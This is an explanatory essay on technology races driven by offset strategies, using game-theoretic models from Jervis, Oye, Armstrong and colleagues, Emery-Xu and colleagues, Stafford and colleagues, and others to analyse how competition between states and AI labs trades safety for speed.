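# Racing for a technology to offset a rival's other advantages, and what this does to the pace and safety of AI

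## Why would a state or firm race for a technology it would rather nobody had?

In a technology race, two or more states or firms hurry to develop a technology, each partly because the others are doing so. Governments have raced for battleships, hydrogen bombs and missiles. Today states and companies race for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In some races, all sides want the same prize. Others begin because one side is weak in some respect, such as the size of its army or the number of its customers, and pushes a new technology to make up for it. Its rival preferred the old situation and would rather the technology did not exist, but builds it anyway because being the only side without it would be worse.

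To offset is to use one capability to make up for a rival's advantage in a different one. The side that pushes a technology for this reason is the offsetting side, and the rival that races in response is the responding side. American defence planners gave the word this technical meaning during the Cold War. Harold Brown, US secretary of defense from 1977 to 1981, explained in *Thoughts on Technology and National Security*, a talk from the mid-1980s, that the United States could not match the Soviet Union in manpower or quantity of equipment. It therefore needed its technological lead to offset Soviet advantages in numbers, geography and the political system, which let Soviet leaders demand more sacrifice from their people in peacetime. For example, he said, better sensors and data processing give commanders better intelligence about the battlefield, so they can concentrate their forces and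 outnumber the enemy at one spot while still outnumbered overall.

Robert Martinage, a former Pentagon official, told Small Wars Journal that the United States had followed such a strategy at least twice, under President Eisenhower in the 1950s and under Brown in the 1970s, both times to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger forces. The motive was partly financial. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, Eisenhower asked how many infantry divisions it would take to deter an invasion of Europe, was told about 90, and judged that the country could not sustain such an army in peacetime, politically or fiscally. He relied on nuclear weapons instead. Firms can reason the same way. A software company with few customers may rush out an AI product that a larger competitor has held back because AI would replace the older product the competitor makes its money from.

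The stronger side often dislikes a new technology because it could offset that side's advantage. The American inventor Robert Fulton hoped that torpedoes, mines and submarines would make up for his country's shortage of warships, and he sent every member of Congress a copy of his *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*. He had earlier worked for the British, and in 1805 he blew up a brig to show the Admiralty what a torpedo could do. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, called Prime Minister Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want", and said they would lose that command if it worked.

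A race for a common prize is different. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that both want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each decides only whether to hurry. Neither has an older advantage to protect or a weakness elsewhere to make up for.

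Overall strength is also distinct from position in the race. The leader is the side ahead in developing the technology, and the laggard is the side behind. An offsetting side can be either. In Brown's day, the United States was outnumbered but well ahead in electronics, while a country that turns to AI because its army is small may start years behind.

### What makes standing still look dangerous

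*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of why states that want only to keep what they have end up arming against each other. No government stands above them to enforce promises. Many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so the others respond in kind, a pattern known as the security dilemma. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors.

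Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain. But Britain's own navy, which it needed to protect its shipping, could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade whenever the two countries quarrelled, so the Germans could see their fleet as a response. Most cases of offsetting are probably similar, in that the side introducing the new weapon sees it as a remedy for a long-standing danger, while its rival sees it as the start of a race.

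The strength of the dilemma depends a good deal on first-mover advantage, which is what a developer gains by having the technology before its rivals. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. A side that would rather nobody had the technology is concerned instead with the loss it would suffer if a rival got there first. Researchers who model races call the severity of this loss enmity, on a scale from 0 (indifferent to a rival's success) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Americans argued over that loss when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and they could have disagreed about whether to race even if they had agreed on every technical fact about the bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of the programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive even a Soviet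 lead. Its advocates answered that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

Shared risk is the risk that an unsafe technology will harm all sides, whoever built it and whoever won the race. If a terrorist uses a carelessly released AI model to design a pathogen, the outbreak will not be confined to the developer's country.

Competition can raise that risk through the safety-speed trade-off, the choice between using time and resources to make a technology safe and using them to finish sooner. For example, an AI developer that expects a rival's release in six months could spend two of those months testing whether its new model helps people build weapons, or skip most of the tests and release two months earlier. Some developers limit themselves with a safety framework, a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further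 development or release, but they can usually change these rules. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. This is plausible for tests that only delay a release, but less so for work that also makes the product more reliable, because a developer that skips it may lose the saved time to repairs.

### A constructed example

A simple game combines these pressures. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't describe any actual pair of countries. Side A has stronger conventional forces. Side B can build a technology, X, that would offset this advantage, but A can build X too. Each side decides without knowing the other's decision. The numbers below show the value of each outcome to each side, with A's first.

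| | B does not build X | B builds X |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build X** | 4, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds X** | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

If neither builds the weapon, A keeps its conventional superiority (4) and B remains weaker (0). If only B builds it, A loses its advantage (0) and B becomes the stronger side (3). If only A builds it, B is even weaker than before (−1), but A gets 3 instead of 4 because it has paid for a weapon it did not need. If both build it, A recovers part of its lead but has to pay for the weapon (2), and B is somewhat better off than when it started (1).

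B builds X whatever it expects A to do. If A stays out, B gets 3 by building and 0 by not building. If A builds, B gets 1 by building and −1 by not building.

A's best choice depends on B. If B doesn't build X, A gets 4 by leaving X alone and only 3 by building it, so A would not start a race. But A can work out that B will build X, in which case A gets 2 by building and 0 by abstaining, so A builds too. A ends up with 2, half of what it had when neither side was building, and B gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

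In 1903, British officers reasoned much as A does when they considered building a railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In a memorandum that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson compared three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. Since its position would at least be no worse, Nicholson favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither country would build, which is the outcome A likes best in the game. A government that has stopped considering that outcome will race even against a rival that might have held back.

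A builds because its payoff is 0 when only B has X. If that payoff were 2.5, meaning A could live fairly comfortably with B's monopoly, A would not build, whatever B did. Jervis argues more generally that a state which can survive being cheated or surprised can wait and see what others do. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb programme were in effect claiming that America's payoff would be high if only its rival had the bomb, while advocates were claiming it would be close to the bottom of the scale.

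### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Writers on arms races, and lately on AI, often use the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a version with nuclear weapons in which a side loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its rival if it builds them first. A side that builds alone then gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1. Each side is better off building whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had built. According to the post, the decision to use nuclear weapons has an entirely different structure, so whether the name fits depends on which decision an analyst has in mind.

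Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual restraint to a race, but in the game above only A does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, sorted such situations by how each player ranks the outcomes. A's ranking is that of a stag hunt, in which both players like mutual restraint best and abandon it only for fear that the other will. B would most like to build alone, then to race, then to stay at the starting position, and would least like A to build alone. Oye calls a game Deadlock when at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. He holds that conflict is then inevitable, because no agreement simply to hold back can benefit both. He advises analysts who see a conflict to check whether the players lack a common interest before asking why they failed to act on one.

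Oye's advice applies to the familiar proposal of a treaty under which neither side builds X. Such a treaty would return both sides to the starting position, which is A's best outcome in the table. B would give up a payoff of 1 to go back to 0, so it will see the offer as a request to stay weak. B may refuse even if it isn't hostile and understands the dangers of racing.

B might accept restraint if A also offered a concession, such as pulling troops back from the border. Suppose A loses exactly as much from the concession as B gains. B gets 1 from the race, so the concession has to be worth more than 1. A gets 4 from restraint and 2 from the race, so it will give up anything less than 2. If the concession is worth 1.5, A ends up with 2.5 and B with 1.5, and both are better off than if they raced. There is more room for agreement when A loses less from the concession than B gains. Oye treats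 such linkage between issues as one way to change the payoffs, and governments have tried it in several forms, some of which traded one military advantage for another.

Both sides would still be tempted to cheat after reaching an agreement. B could accept the concession and build X in secret, for a total of 4.5, or 3 if A managed to take the concession back in time. Both are more than the 1.5 B gets by keeping the bargain. If A withholds the concession and builds X while B holds back, A gets 3 instead of 2.5. A suitable concession therefore turns a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather keep the bargain than race but would do better still by breaking it while the other kept it. That is some progress, because there are ways to make cheating in a prisoner's dilemma less of a problem. Jervis mentions inspection, and splitting a large exchange into a series of small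 ones so that neither side loses much before it notices a breach.

Shared risk can also give B a reason to want restraint, but the risk must be large to change what B does. Suppose that X is dangerous, and that both sides lose 2 if anyone builds it. The race now yields 0 for A and −1 for B, so both would prefer the starting position, and B would need no concession to prefer it. B still builds, because if A abstains, B gets 1 by building alone and 0 by holding back, and if A builds, the harm comes anyway and B would rather have X than not. Mutual restraint becomes stable only when the shared loss exceeds 3, and even then the race is stable too, since neither side gains by stopping alone. Abraham and colleagues find a similar divide in their race between identical countries. When the gain from hurrying is larger than the shared harm, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller,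 they face a coordination problem in which either mutual caution or mutual haste can last. In both games, there is a range of shared harm in which all sides would prefer not to race but each still has reason to.

The table leaves out speed and safety, because each side either builds X or does not. Applying it to real weapons or to AI therefore requires three further claims, and evidence could count against any of them. The first is that the pressure speeds development, so that responding sides start earlier or spend more than they otherwise would. The second is that the pressure lowers safety, which does not follow from speed alone, since a side can also race by spending more money and keep its tests. The third is that the pressure can be relieved by a bargain, by better information about what the rival is doing, or by making it less dangerous to come second.

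## When does competition lead developers to give up safety for speed?

Competition threatens safety when a developer can gain ground by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, and much of the later theory adapts its model. Several teams are trying to build the first AI, which they all expect to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' AIs never come into use, so only the winner's safety matters.

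A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is therefore the gap in value between the team's own success and a rival's, divided by the gap between its own success and a disaster. It can be low because the teams like each other, or because they think a disaster would be much worse than losing.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. This seldom changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but if they range only up to 0.1, a team can beat almost any rival by being slightly more careless.

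### What the teams know about each other

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All n teams then choose the same safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so its expected gain is εse/µ. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, every team takes all possible precautions.

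With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability c now chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams this is c/(1 + e). Weaker teams therefore take more safety risks than stronger ones.

With public information, everyone knows every developer's capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to set its own safety more than Δ below s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

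For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A lead of 0.5 would make the leader perfectly safe when enmity is 0.5, but not when it is 1.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with µ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

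| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The units of capability and safety are arbitrary, so these numbers are not forecasts for any real race, and their order is more informative than their size. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, total ignorance is the safest state, but at moderate enmity private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge. This is an exception to their summary that danger grows the more teams know. A team that knows only its own strength can never be sure that it is far ahead, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.67. When capabilities are public, a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, and this happens in a quarter of all races.

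Public information becomes the most dangerous case when capability matters more. With µ = 2 and enmity 1, the formulas give a 0 percent chance of disaster with no information, 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. A disaster under private information requires a weak winner, so all the teams must be weak, whereas under public information it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability.

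### Stakes outside the race

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given number that is the same for every team. Enmity could also include whatever a side would lose elsewhere if its rival got the technology, though this reading goes beyond their paper. Suppose a country's enmity would be 0.4 if only the technology itself were at stake, but 0.8 if the technology would also cancel out the country's superior army. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.75 when both countries' enmity is 0.4, but only 0.375 when it is 0.8.

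If the two sides have different enmities, the laggard's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be, because the leader must keep the laggard from finding it worthwhile to overtake. A leader with little at stake elsewhere may therefore have to cut its precautions because its rival has a great deal at stake. This is likely in cases of offsetting, where the responding side stands to lose an advantage it already has.

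In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons why enmity between racing states might be high: the states are already rivals, or the technology is so important that losing the race would seriously harm a state's security. They expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner.

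### When the better team can lose

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each competitor is equally likely to win. As m approaches infinity, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, including the rule s = Δ/e.

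If two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 percent in the original model. It rises to 73 percent if m = 10, and to about 52 percent if m = 1. A state has little reason to cut safety when doing so barely improves its chances, and less decisive races are safer in most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine.

This is also why they disagree with the earlier paper about whether knowing a rival's capability is dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The second effect can dominate when the race is very decisive, because the smallest cut may settle a close race. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Secrecy then leaves more of the danger in place, because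 a weak state still knows that it is weak, still takes risks to make up for it, and now sometimes wins. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6.

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify. They suggest that it is low when researchers are unsure how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much closer to a bomb an extra million dollars would bring a country. A race may therefore become more dangerous as it nears its end, when the remaining steps are clear and spending more and moving faster more reliably lead to progress.

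Both models also assume that the sides choose their level of safety once and cannot observe and respond to each other. When they can respond, secrecy has another drawback. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

### Whether to hurry at all

In the race that Abraham and colleagues model, the two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, not from a sliding scale of safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows:

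| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country whose rival keeps to baseline gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first rather than second. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, it equals 2. If the shared cost c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 5 instead of the 6 it would have had if both had kept to baseline. If c is 3, a country will keep to baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same.

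In the right-hand column, c appears in both rows and cancels out, so its size cannot deter a country that expects its rival to accelerate. This cancellation is central to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. Tan finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter them and only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy despite an expected loss. He says his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they model the choice before a race has begun, whereas he models a race in which each side already assumes the other will rush.

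Firms can be in the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms sometimes race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things they would like to relax. If the second country to accelerate raised the shared cost by a further amount d, it would join the race only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) were larger than d. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economic fields.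 If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Once a state considers the catastrophe bad enough, it pauses even if its rival does not. So the size of a disaster can deter a state from racing only if the state could make the disaster less likely by stopping. Tan assumes it could not. This seems too strong for two large AI programmes, either of which could go wrong by itself, but about right for a trailing state whose rival is months from finishing.

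Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive. Each country collects returns from ordinary AI in the meantime: C per round if both keep to baseline, and F if it alone accelerates. If p is the probability that a round passes without AGI, keeping to baseline is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the example with a shared cost of 1, the square bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, caution has to bring in at least 0.11 more per round than haste. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to bring in at least 1 more. So countries that believe AGI is near need a much better reason to be patient. Because this prediction depends on what countries believe, a false alarm would have the same effect as real progress.

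### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

These models show that rivalry can speed up development, but not by how much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the causes of this speed-up. He considers three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, racing labs use half their computing power to make models more capable and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the period would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

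Delay makes the labs safer in this scenario because safety research has more time to produce results before each new level of capability. Gan measures the benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) from one more month of waiting. A lab waits only if the benefit is above some hurdle. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which reflects only that later profits are worth less than earlier ones. For a racing lab it is 8.3 percent, made up of three parts:

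- 0.25 points for the same preference for earlier profits;
- 0.50 points because each lab bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality;
- 7.5 points for the contest, meaning the better odds of commercial leadership that come with finishing sooner.

Gan calculated the 7.5 points rather than observing them. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strongly the contest must reward speed for that to be their best choice. The result implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is not implausible. But the contest's part of the hurdle is whatever the other two causes don't explain, and Gan acknowledges that his starting assumptions largely determine its size.

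He also asks how much of the extra danger would disappear without the contest. If labs no longer gained by finishing ahead of each other, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count the whole hazard of its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, but there is no single correct figure for the contest's share. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take larger risks for any given prize.

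The contest's share of the gap also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to make labs spend more than half of their computing power on capability research, and the contest accounts for none of the gap in his calculation. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not estimating the risk of a takeoff at full speed. His finding that the contest dominates therefore depends on assuming that the danger is very high.

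Gan's model fixes each lab's safety research at 5 percent of its computing power, so labs can't skimp on safety as they do in the earlier models. The danger comes instead from reaching dangerous capabilities too soon. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent for every lab, they respond by putting 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. A developer can keep or even expand its safety team and still lose much of the benefit by going faster.

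In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competition reduces safety: when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams increase the danger in most cases. The exception is when capabilities are private and count for much more than precautions. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

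### How well do the assumptions hold?

Nearly everything above assumes that making AI safer slows its development. AI researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several studies that found such a loss. Lin and colleagues found that training with human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that greater safety came with a larger loss of ability.

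Newer work suggests this loss is avoidable, although the survey defines it as inevitable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic data to a developer's existing training data. The method improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

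In theory, a leader's level of safety depends heavily on how much safety lowers its score. If a unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the same derivation as before shows that a leader's safety would double from Δ/e to 2Δ/e. But training methods that reduce this loss do not shorten a test that has to finish before release.

Some safety work helps a firm compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in prevention. It treats catastrophic risks as the exception, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The pressure to cut safety is therefore probably strongest for slow work to prevent rare disasters, since customers have little chance to notice that work.

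Most of the models also assume that there is one winner. Tan goes furthest, giving the side that comes second a payoff of about zero. If the laggard can easily copy the leader's work, B moves closer to A in the model of Abraham and colleagues, and the reward for hurrying shrinks. If coming second is better, nobody has a reason to accelerate first. In Gan's scenario, making a head start half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what a country gains by racing, and that its racing makes its opponents more likely to race too.

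Having more than one successful developer can also reduce safety, because a loser that tests or deploys its technology can cause a disaster through carelessness too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. When enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, two states that contribute equally to the danger choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's safety mattered. The exception is when they would still take every precaution.

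The least plausible assumption is that all sides see the same risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that, if the rival pauses, building is worthwhile only when P is less than W/(W + D), where P is the probability that superintelligence ends in disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. The threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50 percent for someone who thinks the harm and the value are equally large. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10 percent or more, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero.

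One unworried side is enough to start a race. In the numerical example for the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country accelerates against a cautious rival if it thinks the shared cost is below 2. If one country puts the cost at 3 and the other at 1, the second accelerates whatever the first does. The first would have preferred to keep to baseline, but it accelerates too if it knows what the second believes. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that a state that minds a disaster a great deal takes fewer precautions against a less worried rival than against an equally worried one.

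## Who takes the greater risks, the leader or the laggard?

A side that wants a new technology to offset its rival's other advantages may be ahead or behind in developing it, so it matters whether the leader or the laggard takes more risks. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams take more risks when capabilities are private. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more risks as its lead narrows, because its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams (s = Δ/e). Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, whereas in most real races a developer can also wait, learn more and decide again, and a laggard may catch up in the meantime.

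### Deploying a technology before it is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race of this kind between two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology, without knowing what the other will do. A state that deploys can use the most capable version its knowledge allows, or a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. If the period ends without a victory or a disaster, the race continues, and each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

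When both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version goes first, and the other is tried only if the first fails without causing a disaster. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting is worth −e, where e is enmity. Deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, because there is a 60 percent chance that nothing happens and the laggard's position is unchanged. It therefore deploys if enmity is above 0.25. With a weaker version that had a 5 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.67.

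In the full model the laggard might also catch up, but its decision still depends on how much it minds losing and how well its current version works. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile and fairly capable laggard uses a risky technology even if it doesn't catch up, while one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses it only if it does.

Once the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy a version that is as capable as its old one but better understood, so the risk of disaster might be 1 percent instead of 10. If both states wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so the average loss from waiting is e/2, where e is enmity. Deploying the safer version is then worthwhile if 0.4 × e/2 is more than 0.01, which is true when enmity is above 0.05.

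Whether a close race is safer depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.15, the laggard waits while it is behind and starts to take a small risk once it draws level. At 0.5, it already takes a 10 percent risk while behind, so the race becomes safer when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is still close enough to win, but only by cutting corners.

A laggard that takes big risks also gives the leader a reason to deploy a technology it would otherwise have kept testing, because winning first ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. This is probably more common when one side is racing to offset a rival's other advantages, because offsetting tends to raise enmity, and if that side trails, it may have no other way to make up for its weakness.

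### How a safety advance can make a race more dangerous

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is known as risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that it can partly undo a safety advance, or even outweigh it. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and a version one step below a state's limit carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. They then vary the risk of deploying the most capable version. Working through the model with their settings gives these results:

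| Risk from deploying the most capable version once | What the states do before either masters the technology | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| **18%** | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most capable version if they draw level | 9% |
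| **15%** | Both always deploy the most capable version | 16% |
| **6%** | Both always deploy the most capable version | 6% |

An advance that cuts the risk from 22 to 15 percent makes the race about four times as dangerous, because both states stop waiting. Even an advance that cut it to 6 percent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than at the start. Once both states are deploying their most capable versions, every further improvement makes the race safer.

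When enmity between rivals is 0.6 instead of 0.3, states will deploy their most capable versions at higher levels of risk. A safety advance is therefore less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk states would take in response, or work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead.

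This could matter for autonomous weapons, their example. Major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous ones for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to go ahead despite substantial remaining risks. This assumes that governments notice the improvement and judge it correctly. The jumps in the table are also sudden partly because it has only three levels of knowledge, and a real government would probably change its behaviour more gradually.

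### Gambling and giving up

Economists have a more general reason to expect laggards to gamble. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, considers a race in which each competitor chooses between a safe and a risky way to make progress. He gives conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard takes the risk, as a sports team does when it is behind and has nothing to lose.

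For example, suppose that two firms have one round left and the leader is 1 point ahead. A safe project adds 2 points for certain. A risky project also adds 2 points on average, but it has a 25 percent chance of adding nothing, a 50 percent chance of adding 2 and a 25 percent chance of adding 4. The laggard's chances of winning are as follows:

| | Laggard plays safe | Laggard takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
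| **Leader plays safe** | 0% | 25% |
| **Leader takes the risk** | 25% | 31% |

The laggard is better off with the risky project and the leader with the safe one, whatever the other does. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find the same pattern in a contest without a fixed end, where patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

In these models, however, a risky project is one whose progress is hard to predict, and a bad result hurts only the firm that chose it. An AI company that bets on an untested design takes this kind of risk, but it can still test the finished system thoroughly. The argument gives reason to expect less safety only if the laggard gambles by skipping precautions, or if a failed project would harm other people.

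A laggard can also give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can end a race. In their first example, a firm's chance of making a discovery depends on how long it has been doing research, and the prize is too small for two firms to profit if both keep going until one succeeds. The firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival. The other firm foresees this and drops out at once, even though it might have made the discovery first.

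The result changes if a laggard can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. This can happen when research has several stages and the laggard completes one first, or when the leader learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and those that fall far enough behind drop out. Secrecy can therefore keep a laggard in a race it would otherwise abandon.

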